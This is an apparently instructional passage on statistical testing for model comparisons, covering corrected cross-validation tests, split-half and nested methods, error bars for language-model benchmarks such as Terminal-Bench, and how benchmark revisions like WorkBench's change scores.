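| True correlation | Ordinary test, 10 folds | Ordinary test, 300 folds | Corrected test, 10 folds |
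|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 63% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 82% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 86% | 19% |

Repeating 10-fold cross-validation 30 times with new shuffles gives 300 folds. More repeats shrink the calculated standard error but don't reduce the error due to which examples happened to be in the dataset, so with enough repeats almost any two equally good methods will differ "significantly".

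Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the false positive rate on real data, which required two methods that were different but equally good. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 items from a large dataset and made two copies of it. In each copy they shuffled the labels of the same share of items, say 10%, but chose the items separately. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies, with the same folds, and scored both models against the original labels. Both copies contain the same amount of noise, so neither model has an advantage on average, and any significant difference is a false positive.

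They repeated this on up to 100 separate samples per scenario. The 420 scenarios covered ten noise levels, three ways of tuning and four datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways. With one round of 10-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, had an average false positive rate of about 19%. The rate was significantly above 5% in about 64% of scenarios. With 30 rounds, the average rose to 77%, and the rate was above 5% in every scenario. In the three-part model, a rate of 19% with ten folds corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13.

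Entering single items into the t-test instead of fold averages raised its false positive rate further, from 24% to 38% for one round on the metabolic data. With 1,000 items, the test then uses 1,000 differences, although all the items in a fold were scored with the same pair of trained models.

These figures may not fully carry over to comparisons of real algorithms. Each copy keeps the same shuffled labels in all ten rounds, so a copy whose shuffled labels happen to do little harm has an advantage in every fold. Two real algorithms trained on the same labels differ for other reasons, so their between-fold correlation may be higher or lower.

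### What published studies do

Zeng and colleagues also searched for biomedical articles that compared models by cross-validation. They found 1,875 published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. More than half (54%) did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval, and most of the others did not use fold scores or described their procedure too vaguely to judge. Of the remaining 210 articles, 204 (97%) used a test that treats folds as independent. Four of the other six used the corrected t-test described next.

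The share was similarly high in journals with strict reporting rules and among articles that shared their data or code. But there were only six exceptions, so these comparisons could reveal only a very strong pattern. The 97% figure also doesn't measure how many of the conclusions are wrong, as Zeng and colleagues point out. A large enough lead is still significant after a correction, and readers can often check this from the published numbers.

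### The corrected resampled t-test

The simplest remedy is to assume a value for $\rho$. Since $S^2$ is on average $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, dividing the true variance of $\bar{D}$ by it gives the factor by which the evaluator should multiply $S^2$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D})}{(1-\rho)\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, set $\rho$ to the test share, as in their approximation for repeated splits. With $n_1$ training items and $n_2$ test items, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is then $n_2/n_1$, and the test becomes

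$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_2}{n_1}}}.$$

In the example, the factor is 1/10 + 1/9 instead of 1/10. The standard error rises from 0.63 to 0.92 points, so $t$ falls to 1.63 and $p$ rises to about 0.14. The confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points. The data are compatible with no difference between the methods and with a lead of more than 3 points for A, so the evaluator should report the comparison as unresolved, not as a tie.

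A reader can apply the correction to a published result without the original data, because it only multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 + J n_2/n_1}$:

| Design | Standard error grows by a factor of | Ordinary t needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, one round | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold, one round | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 20 random splits, 20% test | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold, 30 rounds | 5.9 | 11.5 |

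For one round of 10-fold cross-validation, an ordinary p-value below about 0.009 therefore remains below 0.05 after correction.

The corrected test's weak point is the correlation it assumes between folds. Nadeau and Bengio developed the test for random splits, whose test parts overlap. The folds in a single round share no test items, so any correlation between them has to come from the training data, and the test share is only a rule of thumb for its size. The true correlation depends on the algorithms and the dataset. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with 5 folds and in 44% with 10 folds. Chance explains very little of this, because a scenario with 100 samples needs at least ten false positives to count as significantly above 5%. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis with another way of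 simulating equal methods, the corrected test's false positives stayed under control. The test's reliability depends on where the correlation between folds comes from, which an evaluator usually does not know.

The test also works with repeated cross-validation. If 30 rounds gave the same average and standard deviation as the single round, the standard error would be 0.68 points and p would be about 0.03. Adding more rounds can never bring the standard error below $S/3$, or 0.67 points. Because extra rounds can make a nonsignificant result significant, the evaluator should fix the number of rounds before seeing any scores.

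A common mistake is to average the ten folds of each round first and enter the 30 averages into the formula. These averages vary much less than single folds because every round uses the whole dataset, and the correlation between them is much higher than 0.1. If they had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, the formula would give a standard error of 0.24 instead of 0.68. Evaluators who don't want to code the formula can run the corrected test in the machine-learning software Weka with *Class PairedCorrectedTTester*.

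### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's 5×2 test avoids choosing a correlation by using training sets that do not overlap. The evaluator divides the dataset into two random halves, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. Five repetitions of this give ten differences, $d_{r1}$ and $d_{r2}$ for $r = 1$ to 5. Each pair provides a variance estimate $s_r^2 = (d_{r1}-d_{r2})^2/2$, and the test compares

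$$t = \frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} s_r^2}}$$

with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This treats the five variance estimates as independent, which is only approximately true because all five divisions use the same items.

The numerator of $t$ is only the first difference, so the result depends on the order of the pairs, which is arbitrary. Suppose the five pairs are (2.5, 0.5), (1, 2), (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3), so that the average is again 1.5 points. The variance estimates average 2.3, so $t = 2.5/\sqrt{2.3} = 1.65$ and p is about 0.16. The p-value would be 0.10 if (3, 0) came first, and 1 if (0, 3) came first, because $t$ would then be 0.

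Alpaydin's F-test from 1999 removes this problem by using all ten differences in the numerator:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5} (d_{r1}^2 + d_{r2}^2)}{2\sum_{r=1}^{5} s_r^2}$$

For these pairs, $F$ is 34/23 = 1.48 in any order, well below the 4.74 needed for significance at the 5% level. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, both versions kept false positives at or below 5%. The F-test detected real differences more often than the t-test, but both were less sensitive than the split-half test described below. Both tests also train every model on half the data, which may not be the training size the evaluator cares about.

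Some brain-imaging studies use a cruder test that is even less sensitive. It doubles the share of folds won by the overall loser to get a p-value, so A has to win more than 97.5% of folds to reach p < 0.05. This treats the spread of single folds as the uncertainty of the average. With many folds, the variance of the average approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ and the variance across folds is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, so the test is cautious as long as $\rho$ is at most 0.5. When $\rho$ is 0.1, the variance it uses is nine times too large.

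### The split-half test SHARP

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated), which measures the correlation instead of assuming it. In each of $J$ repetitions, the evaluator divides the dataset into two random halves and runs K-fold cross-validation of both methods inside each half. Averaging the score differences between the methods over the folds gives one difference per half.

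The two halves have no items in common, so their differences are independent and each contains its own dataset luck. The gap between them therefore reveals the full variance $\sigma^2$, including the part that standard cross-validation hides. Halves from different repetitions have items in common, and the gaps between those are smaller. In symbols, half the average squared gap is

$$\sigma^2 \text{ within a repetition} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\rho)\sigma^2 \text{ between repetitions}.$$

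If the first comes out at 4 and the second at 2, then $\rho$ is 0.5. The variance of the overall average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),$$

which is 2.0 for 60 repetitions. The standard error is 1.4 points, so a lead of 1.5 points would be only about one standard error. The published version of the test uses a likelihood method that estimates both quantities on the assumption that the methods are equally good. Of the variants that Zeng and colleagues tried, it controlled false positives best.

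SHARP controlled false positives in nearly all of the 420 scenarios. When one of the two copies had clean labels and was truly better, SHARP with 5 folds detected this more often than any other valid test. Its detection rate was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time. The corrected t-test was a close second in detection, and the two were about equal in the alternative simulation. SHARP's inventors ran these comparisons on four datasets with one algorithm each, and none of the algorithms was a neural network.

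With 1,000 items and 5 folds inside each half, SHARP trains each model on only 400 items, compared with 900 in ordinary 10-fold cross-validation. If B overtakes A only with more data, SHARP can consistently pick A even though B is better on the full dataset. Eve and colleagues found on real data that the ranking of algorithms can change with the size of the training set. The 60 repetitions also require 600 training runs per method. Because all the halves come from the same items, these repetitions do not give 60 independent estimates of the variance.

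### Nested cross-validation intervals

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani estimate the uncertainty by checking cross-validation's estimate against data it has not used. They set one of ten folds aside and run cross-validation on the other nine to get an estimated score, then train on all nine and test on the fold they set aside. If the two scores are far apart, either the estimate was poor or that fold happened to be unusually easy or hard.

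The luck of the single fold is easy to calculate, because its items played no part in training. Its variance is the variance of the item scores, $s^2$, divided by the number of items in the fold, $m$. Subtracting it leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation:

$$\text{average of } (\text{estimate} - \text{new score})^2 \;-\; \text{average of } \frac{s^2}{m}$$

If the squared gaps average 9.0 and chance is calculated to contribute 7.5 of that, the mean squared error is the remaining 1.5, and the standard error is its square root, 1.2 points. To compare two methods, the evaluator scores each item as the difference between the two methods' scores on it.

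In experiments by Bates and colleagues, these intervals had about the right coverage in many cases where ordinary cross-validation intervals were too narrow. But the method subtracts one noisy number from another of similar size, so it needs many reshuffles to give a stable result. With ten folds, each reshuffle takes up to 100 training runs per method, which limits it to models that train quickly. Zeng and colleagues did not include it among the 12 tests they compared with SHARP. (Researchers also use the name "nested cross-validation" for tuning inside each training set, which is a different procedure and does not correct the standard error.)

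### The probability of winning a single run

With enough data, a difference of 0.1 points can be statistically significant even if nobody would notice it in use. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore estimate $P(A>B)$, the probability that method A beats method B when both are trained and tested once on the same split, as the share of paired runs that A wins. They call A better if the lower end of the 95% interval for $P(A>B)$ is above 0.5, which is meant to exclude chance, and the upper end is above 0.75, which is meant to exclude differences too small to matter.

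If the differences are normally distributed, a method that wins 75% of runs leads by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. In the example, A leads by 0.75 standard deviations, so it should win about 77% of folds. If A won eight of ten folds, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.0. The lower end is not above 0.5, so A would not count as better under this criterion either.

More runs are needed to reach a firm conclusion. If $\gamma$ is the probability of winning that the evaluator wants to detect, with 5% false positives and 5% missed differences, the number of runs is at least

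$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma - 0.5)}\right)^2.$$

This gives 29 runs for a probability of 0.75, 181 for 0.6 and 722 for 0.55. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because it separated chance from typical published improvements in all five of their tasks. They say each research community should set its own threshold.

In simulations based on those tasks, the criterion gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the meaningful differences. Two common practices missed more. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the differences. Averaging 50 runs and requiring an improvement as large as a typical published one gave fewer than 5% false positives but missed about 90%.

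The interval for $P(A>B)$ comes from resampling the runs as if they were independent, so fold dependence affects this criterion too. With 29 runs, 20 wins are enough to pass. If the methods are equally good, A wins 20 or more about 3% of the time when the runs are independent and about 14% of the time when they have a correlation of 0.1. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer bootstrap training sets to cross-validation in order to imitate independent samples, but every bootstrap sample still comes from the same dataset.

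A method with the lower average score can also do better on this criterion, as XLM-RoBERTa does on the Yelp reviews. The criterion is better for describing the size of a lead than for replacing a test of the average. An evaluator can report both from the same runs.

### Choosing a test

The cost and the training size often settle the choice:

| Test | Training runs per method | Share of items in each training set |
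|---|---|---|
| Corrected t-test, 10 folds | 10 per round | 90% |
| 5×2 F-test | 10 | 50% |
| SHARP, 5 folds, 60 repetitions | 600 | 40% |
| Nested intervals, 10 folds | up to 100 per reshuffle | 80% to 90% |
| Probability of winning | 29 or more | about 63% with a bootstrap |

Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default for a single dataset and the corrected t-test when data are scarce. The order could reasonably be reversed for most benchmark comparisons. The corrected test compares the methods at nearly the full training size, needs far fewer runs and was almost as sensitive. Its assumption about the correlation is easy to vary, whereas nothing in a SHARP result shows how the methods would rank with more than twice the training data. The following rule takes this into account:

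1. Run both methods on the same folds and calculate one difference per fold. Apply the corrected t-test to these differences, not to single items or to averages over rounds.
2. Repeat the calculation with twice the assumed correlation. For 10 folds, this means replacing 1/9 with 1/4. If A's lead is significant both times, report it as established. If it is significant only the first time, report that it depends on the assumption.
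3. If the models train quickly and the dataset is large enough that halving it is unlikely to change the ranking, use SHARP to check a close result.
4. Report the confidence interval and the share of folds that A won, whatever the p-value. Eve and colleagues found that averaging over many splits puts two methods in the right order far more often than a test within the same cross-validation run finds the difference significant, and that extra splits did not close this gap. A result that is not significant is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equal.
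5. If the claim is about new projects, use one difference per project as the unit.
6. If several datasets are available, test within each and look for agreement. From six datasets on, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one difference per dataset is valid if the datasets are independent. With five, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so it can never reach significance at the 5% level. Even with six to nine it will miss many real differences.
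7. If A has several rivals, divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five rivals, each comparison has to reach 1%. In a competition with hundreds of entries this becomes so strict that, as Bouthillier and colleagues note, the choice among the top entries is partly arbitrary.

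## Error bars for a model that cannot be retrained

Most evaluations of language models and AI agents start from a finished model that is usually too expensive to retrain, so the evaluator has one trained model, one test set and no folds to average. The evaluator can still estimate two sources of chance variation. Different test items would have given a different score, and the spread of results across items shows roughly how different. The model may also answer the same item differently on a second attempt, which the evaluator can check by repeating the item.

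Testing a model cannot show how another training run would have scored. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a set of factual questions, these pairs differed significantly more often than chance would produce. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, they did so less often. The seed alone can make a model better or worse at some tasks, so showing that one training method is better than another still requires several training runs of each.

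### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 500 items once. Both solve 360 items and both fail 75. A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 25, so A scores 80% and B scores 77%. Let $D_i$ be A's result on item $i$ minus B's, which is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is 15/500, or 3.0 points. Its square is 1 on the 65 items where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the variance of $D_i$ is $65/500 - 0.03^2 = 0.129$. The standard error of A's lead is

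$$SE(\bar{D}) = \sqrt{\frac{0.129}{500}} = 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the data favour A but do not quite exclude a tie.

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would combine the two binomial standard errors, 1.8 and 1.9 points, into $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.9^2} = 2.6$ points. The interval would then run from −2.1 to 8.1 points. Matching its precision to that of the paired interval would take 2.6 times as many items. Pairing helps because the models mostly find the same items hard. If $r$ is the correlation between their results, the paired standard error is

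$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Here $r$ is 0.62. Readers cannot calculate it from the two scores, so Miller asks authors to publish it along with the difference and its standard error.

Where authors have not done so, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, the rule gives 1.8 points instead of 1.6. It applies to models with similar scores on items marked right or wrong, and it does not account for items from the same project.

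### Run-to-run noise and item noise

Let $x_i$ be the probability that a model solves item $i$ in one attempt. Some items have a higher $x_i$ than others, so the choice of items affects the score. This is item noise. The model also succeeds on some attempts and fails on others at the same item, which is run-to-run noise. With $K$ attempts at each of $n$ items, the squared standard error is the sum of the two:

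$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

More attempts shrink only the second term. Miller works through a case in which $x_i$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$ is 1/6. For 500 items, this gives:

| Attempts per item | Standard error | Standard error if all attempts counted as independent |
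|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| No limit | 1.3 points | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of pseudo-replication, such as treating five attempts at 500 items as 2,500 independent items. The evaluator can avoid it by averaging the attempts at each item, then dividing the standard deviation of the 500 averages by $\sqrt{500}$. This standard error includes both kinds of noise.

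Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison. Subtracting B's results from A's removes much of the item noise, but the run-to-run noise of both models remains. Wang calculated that two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, would need to differ by 11 points for significance with one attempt and no pairing. They would need 8 points with either pairing or averaging over repeated attempts, and 2 to 4 points with both.

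Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same saved model. On SWE-bench Verified, one run scored higher at every step. The paired difference at a single step was 1.7 standard errors, but it grew to 3.5 when Wang averaged each item's results over five consecutive saved versions.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability $x_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so every $x_i$ becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated attempts cannot reduce. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Run-to-run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item noise dominated at 0.2, but the total noise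 was about the same.

### What a leaderboard's plus-or-minus covers

Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to Terminal-Bench, publishes a copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. The top entry, GPT-6 Astra run with the agent software Codex CLI, scores 87.4% ± 1.8 on 89 tasks. The binomial standard error for 89 tasks at that score is 3.5 points, so a 95% margin would be ± 6.9 points.

The figure of 1.8 seems to be a 95% margin for run-to-run noise alone. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page describes the margins for the previous version as 95% confidence intervals. Terminal-Bench's own site lists many of the same version 2.1 results with margins about half as large, such as 83.8% ± 1.2 where Snorkel AI has 83.8% ± 2.3. The ratio is always close to 1.96, which suggests that Terminal-Bench's site shows one standard error and Snorkel AI shows the 95% margin. If so, the 1.8 corresponds to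 a standard error of about 0.9 points.

Raw results from version 2.0 show that such small margins leave out item noise. simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, counted 344 passes in 445 attempts, five per task, by the agent Droid with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Snorkel AI lists this entry at 77.3% ± 2.2, which implies a standard error of 1.1 points. Even if each of the 445 attempts had been at a different, unrelated task, the standard error would be 2.0 points. The published error can be smaller only if the calculation ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. Wang also says that the paper introducing Terminal-Bench incorrectly based its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone.

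Results for single tasks support this. Harbor, the platform that runs the benchmark, lists repeated attempts by Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. Of the first 20 tasks in alphabetical order, the agent always solved 15, never solved one and had mixed results on four. Only the four mixed tasks add to the estimate of run-to-run noise. If the other 69 tasks are similar, the standard error from this noise is about 1.0 point, close to the 1.1 shown on the leaderboard.

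The published margin can be turned into one that includes both kinds of noise. Assume that GPT-6 Astra made five attempts per task, the minimum in Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*:

- The squared standard error of 0.0092, multiplied by 445 attempts, gives an average $x(1-x)$ of 0.038.
- The total variance of a single attempt is $0.874 \times 0.126 = 0.110$, which leaves 0.073 for $\mathrm{Var}(x)$.
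- The full standard error is $\sqrt{(0.073 + 0.038/5)/89} = 0.030$, or 3.0 points.

The 95% interval for performance on similar tasks is therefore 87.4% plus or minus 5.9 points, more than three times the published margin.

The first two entries on version 2.0 score 84.7% ± 2.1 and 84.5% ± 2.6. If both agents attempted the same tasks again, the second would have almost an even chance of coming out ahead, although Snorkel AI writes of the top ten that the "rank order is real". *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 26 entries by resampling whole tasks with all their attempts. Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 24 did not differ significantly, and neither did 23% of all 325 pairs. The post calls these pairs equivalent, which is too strong, since a test on 89 tasks can easily miss a real difference. It also reports a correlation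 of 0.5 to 0.8 between attempts at the same task, and the calculation for GPT-6 Astra implies 0.66. Because the agents are fairly consistent on each task, adding tasks would narrow the error bars more than adding attempts.

Other leaderboards use the same symbol differently. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, the error bars run from the lowest to the highest score across runs. With two runs, such a range contains the model's long-run average only about half the time. On Harbor, each leaderboard's owner calculates the scores, so even two leaderboards on that platform may not be comparable. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist on which authors state which sources of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

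None of these margins of error include the effect of the test set-up. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and computing power, with the same harness and tasks. Success rates rose as the limits were loosened, and failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Repeated runs under one limit would not have revealed this. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, adds another error by listing only the best agent for each model on its leaderboard. If four agents were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.1 points, the best of the four scores would on average be about 1.1 points too high.

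### Is the benchmark the whole population?

Someone could defend the ±1.8 as the right margin for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 89 tasks and so has no item noise. Wang accepts this reasoning when people care about the specific items, as with a driving test whose questions are published, or a list of important open problems where solving even one is an achievement.

Most people who consult a leaderboard care about other tasks, though, and for them item noise matters even if a model's answers never vary. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But if each model has an even chance of being right on a new question, the number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so luck would typically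 produce a gap of two. Giving both models the same questions does not remove this problem, because the selection may suit one of them.

A better objection is that nobody drew the tasks at random. Miller describes the population behind a benchmark as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Nearly 100 developers contributed to Terminal-Bench, and its organisers removed the easier tasks before releasing version 2.0. The wider margin is best understood as an estimate of how much the score would change if the same process had produced 89 other tasks. A company's own tasks may differ from these in ways that no formula can capture, so the uncertainty about a model's score on them is larger still. The evaluator can print both margins, labelled as 1.8 points for new attempts at these tasks and 5.9 points for new tasks of the same kind.

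### How many items a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate whether the benchmark is large enough. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent items needed to detect a true lead of $\delta$ in 80% of cases, with a 5% false positive rate:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the item noise that remains after pairing, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run-to-run variances of the two models for a single attempt, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts per item. In the 500-item example, the expression in brackets is 0.129, so detecting a 3-point lead takes about 1,130 items, compared with about 2,940 without pairing. With pairing and the same variance, 89 items are enough to detect only leads of about 11 points or more.

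Extra attempts at each question can make up for part of a shortage of questions. In one of Miller's examples, going from one attempt to ten on a 198-question test lowers the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, but this is often unrealistic for specialised work. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, and MLE-bench, which consists of 75 machine-learning competitions.

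### Small test sets

With few items, the normal approximation can give impossible results. A model that solves 14 of 15 competition problems scores 93%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 81% to 106%. The Wilson interval avoids this by pulling the centre towards 50% and adjusting the width. With observed score $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

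For 14 successes in 15 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 99%. The simple Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that every success rate is equally plausible before the test. After $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 14 out of 15, it runs from 70% to 98%.

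Comparisons between two models are at least as fragile. Suppose that on a 20-item test, A solves four items that B fails, and B solves none that A fails. The paired formula gives A a lead of 20 points with an interval from 2 to 38, which looks significant. But the sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss between equally good models, shows that all four would favor the same model one time in eight (p = 0.125). On the 500-item example, the sign test gives p = 0.08, close to the 0.06 from the normal approximation, because 65 disagreements are enough for the approximation to work.

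Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For paired comparisons on the smaller sets, both the normal approximation and resampling the items gave intervals that were much too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that estimates how strongly the two models' results are correlated. A simpler version ignores the correlation but gives a wider interval. For F1, which is not an average over items, they again found that resampling gave intervals that were too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

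Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they drew the models' true success rates from the distribution that the intervals assume. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal ones. The Wilson interval needs no such assumption and also did well for single scores.

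## How a new dataset release changes scores

The margins of error calculated so far apply only if the benchmark stays the same. When maintainers correct an answer, reword a task or extend a time limit, the same model can score several points higher or lower. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name are directly comparable only if they come from the same harness and the same dataset version (one identifiable release of the items, labels and scoring rules).

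### WorkBench: one model, three scores

WorkBench tests whether AI agents can do office work. An agent gets 26 tools for a simulated calendar, inbox, customer list, task board and set of website statistics, and has to carry out 690 tasks, such as booking a meeting with a colleague who has overdue work. The benchmark scores each task by comparing the final state of the databases with the correct one. GPT-4 was the best agent in 2024, with a published score of 43%. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected the benchmark and tested GPT-4 again on both versions. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one.

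Some of the corrections changed answers. In tasks about the "last N days", the date range in the answer key began one day too early, so an agent that counted correctly could fail. In another task, the agent had to find the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the program that computed the answer had dropped everyone who had none.

Other corrections changed the wording. Some tasks always displayed "more than", even where the answer key was based on "less than". Ten tasks required the agent to send an e-mail and showed each line break as the two characters "\n", while the answer key contained real line breaks. An agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten and so lost 1.4 points.

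Styles and Miller also changed the scoring. An agent could end a chart on the last day with data or on the current day, one day later. Both charts showed the same data, but the file name included the end date, and the old scorer accepted only one name. The new scorer accepts both. One search tool that used to return at most five results can now return up to 200. The old limit made it impossible to find out who had the most tasks.

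Styles and Miller sampled GPT-4 the same way on both versions, so they attribute its rise from 49% to 57% to the corrections. That rise of 8 points equals about 55 tasks. The corrections changed the answer or wording of 56 tasks, or 90 to 95 tasks counting those affected by corrected customer data and more lenient grading. To account for the whole rise, about six in ten of those 90 to 95 tasks would have had to change from failures to successes. The corrections also made tool descriptions clearer, which may have helped with other tasks. Styles and Miller do not say how much of the rise came from each change.

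The scores of 43% and 49% are both for the old version, so the new release cannot explain the 6-point difference. The most likely cause is the harness. In 2024, GPT-4 had to write each action as ordinary text for the harness to interpret, whereas the 2026 harness uses structured tool calls. Styles and Miller report that formatting errors dominated the 2024 results and that the new interface removed them. But they do not break down the increase from 43% to 49%, so a change in the model offered as GPT-4 or chance variation between runs could also have contributed. Running the same GPT-4 with both harnesses on the old tasks would separate these causes.

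GPT-4's published score is 43%, but it scores 57% on the corrected version, so comparisons with newer models depend on which score is used. GPT-5.4-nano scored 48.6% on the corrected version, which is above GPT-4's published score but well below its score on the same version. Claude Fable 5, the best model of 2026, scored 97.7%, which is 55 points above GPT-4's published score but 41 points above the new one. Styles and Miller write that completion on the corrected benchmark has roughly doubled since 2024. The increase from 57% to 97.7% is a factor of 1.7.

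Scores can even change between drafts of one paper. An earlier abstract of *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) reports a score of 89% for Claude Opus 4.8, while the later text reports 96.2%. Both report a harmful action rate of 2.5%. Further corrections could have turned harmless failures into successes, but neither text explains the change.

### Other changes in scoring

When AI models judge the answers on a benchmark, changing the judges can change the scores. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) announced that the coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench would use a panel of judge models and run three trials for each model to reduce random variation. However, a panel can also be stricter or more lenient than the judge it replaces.

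Researchers sometimes change the scoring without a new release. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* examined 26 papers that reported results on MassSpecGym, a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra. At least 17 had evaluation problems, including metrics that differed from the benchmark's own. Even when two scores have the same metric name, it helps to check that the same code calculated both.

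### Removed and added tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks from version 3.0. The latest models always solved two of them, two led to refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and set an eight-hour time limit for every task. In the announcement, they tell users to rerun their agents instead of carrying over old results.

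Removing easy tasks lowers scores. Suppose a model solves 70 of 89 tasks, or 79%. The maintainers then remove 23 tasks that every model always solves. The model now solves 47 of 66, or 71%, although its abilities are unchanged. In general, if a benchmark has $n$ tasks, a model's score is $p$ and the maintainers remove $k$ tasks that it always solves, its new score is

$$p' = \frac{np-k}{n-k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p' = \frac{n}{n-k}\,(1-p).$$

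In the example, the failure rate grows by a factor of 89/66, or 1.35. This factor is the same for every model, so the gaps widen but the ranking doesn't change. A rival that solves 66 of the original tasks is 4.5 points behind before the removal and 6.1 points behind afterwards, though the difference is still four tasks. Removing tasks that nobody solves raises scores instead. Without ten such tasks, 70 of 89 becomes 70 of 79, or 89%. Scores fall when a release adds hard tasks and rise when it adds easy ones.

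Removing a task that only some models solve can also change the ranking. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks, two of which led to refusals. Removing those two could change the ranking because models differ in what they refuse to do.

Scores from the two versions are therefore a poor measure of progress. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench page, Claude Opus 5 leads version 3.0 with 42.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 4.0 with 64.8%. The 22-point rise combines the effects of a newer model, longer time limits, repaired tasks and removed tasks. No model is in the listed top three for both versions, so this list cannot be used to separate those effects.

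### Tasks that change between releases

A task that depends on the internet can change while the dataset's files stay the same. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a video from YouTube. YouTube kept changing its protection against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next, according to the version 2.0 announcement (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Two evaluators who ran the same release a month apart could therefore get different scores.

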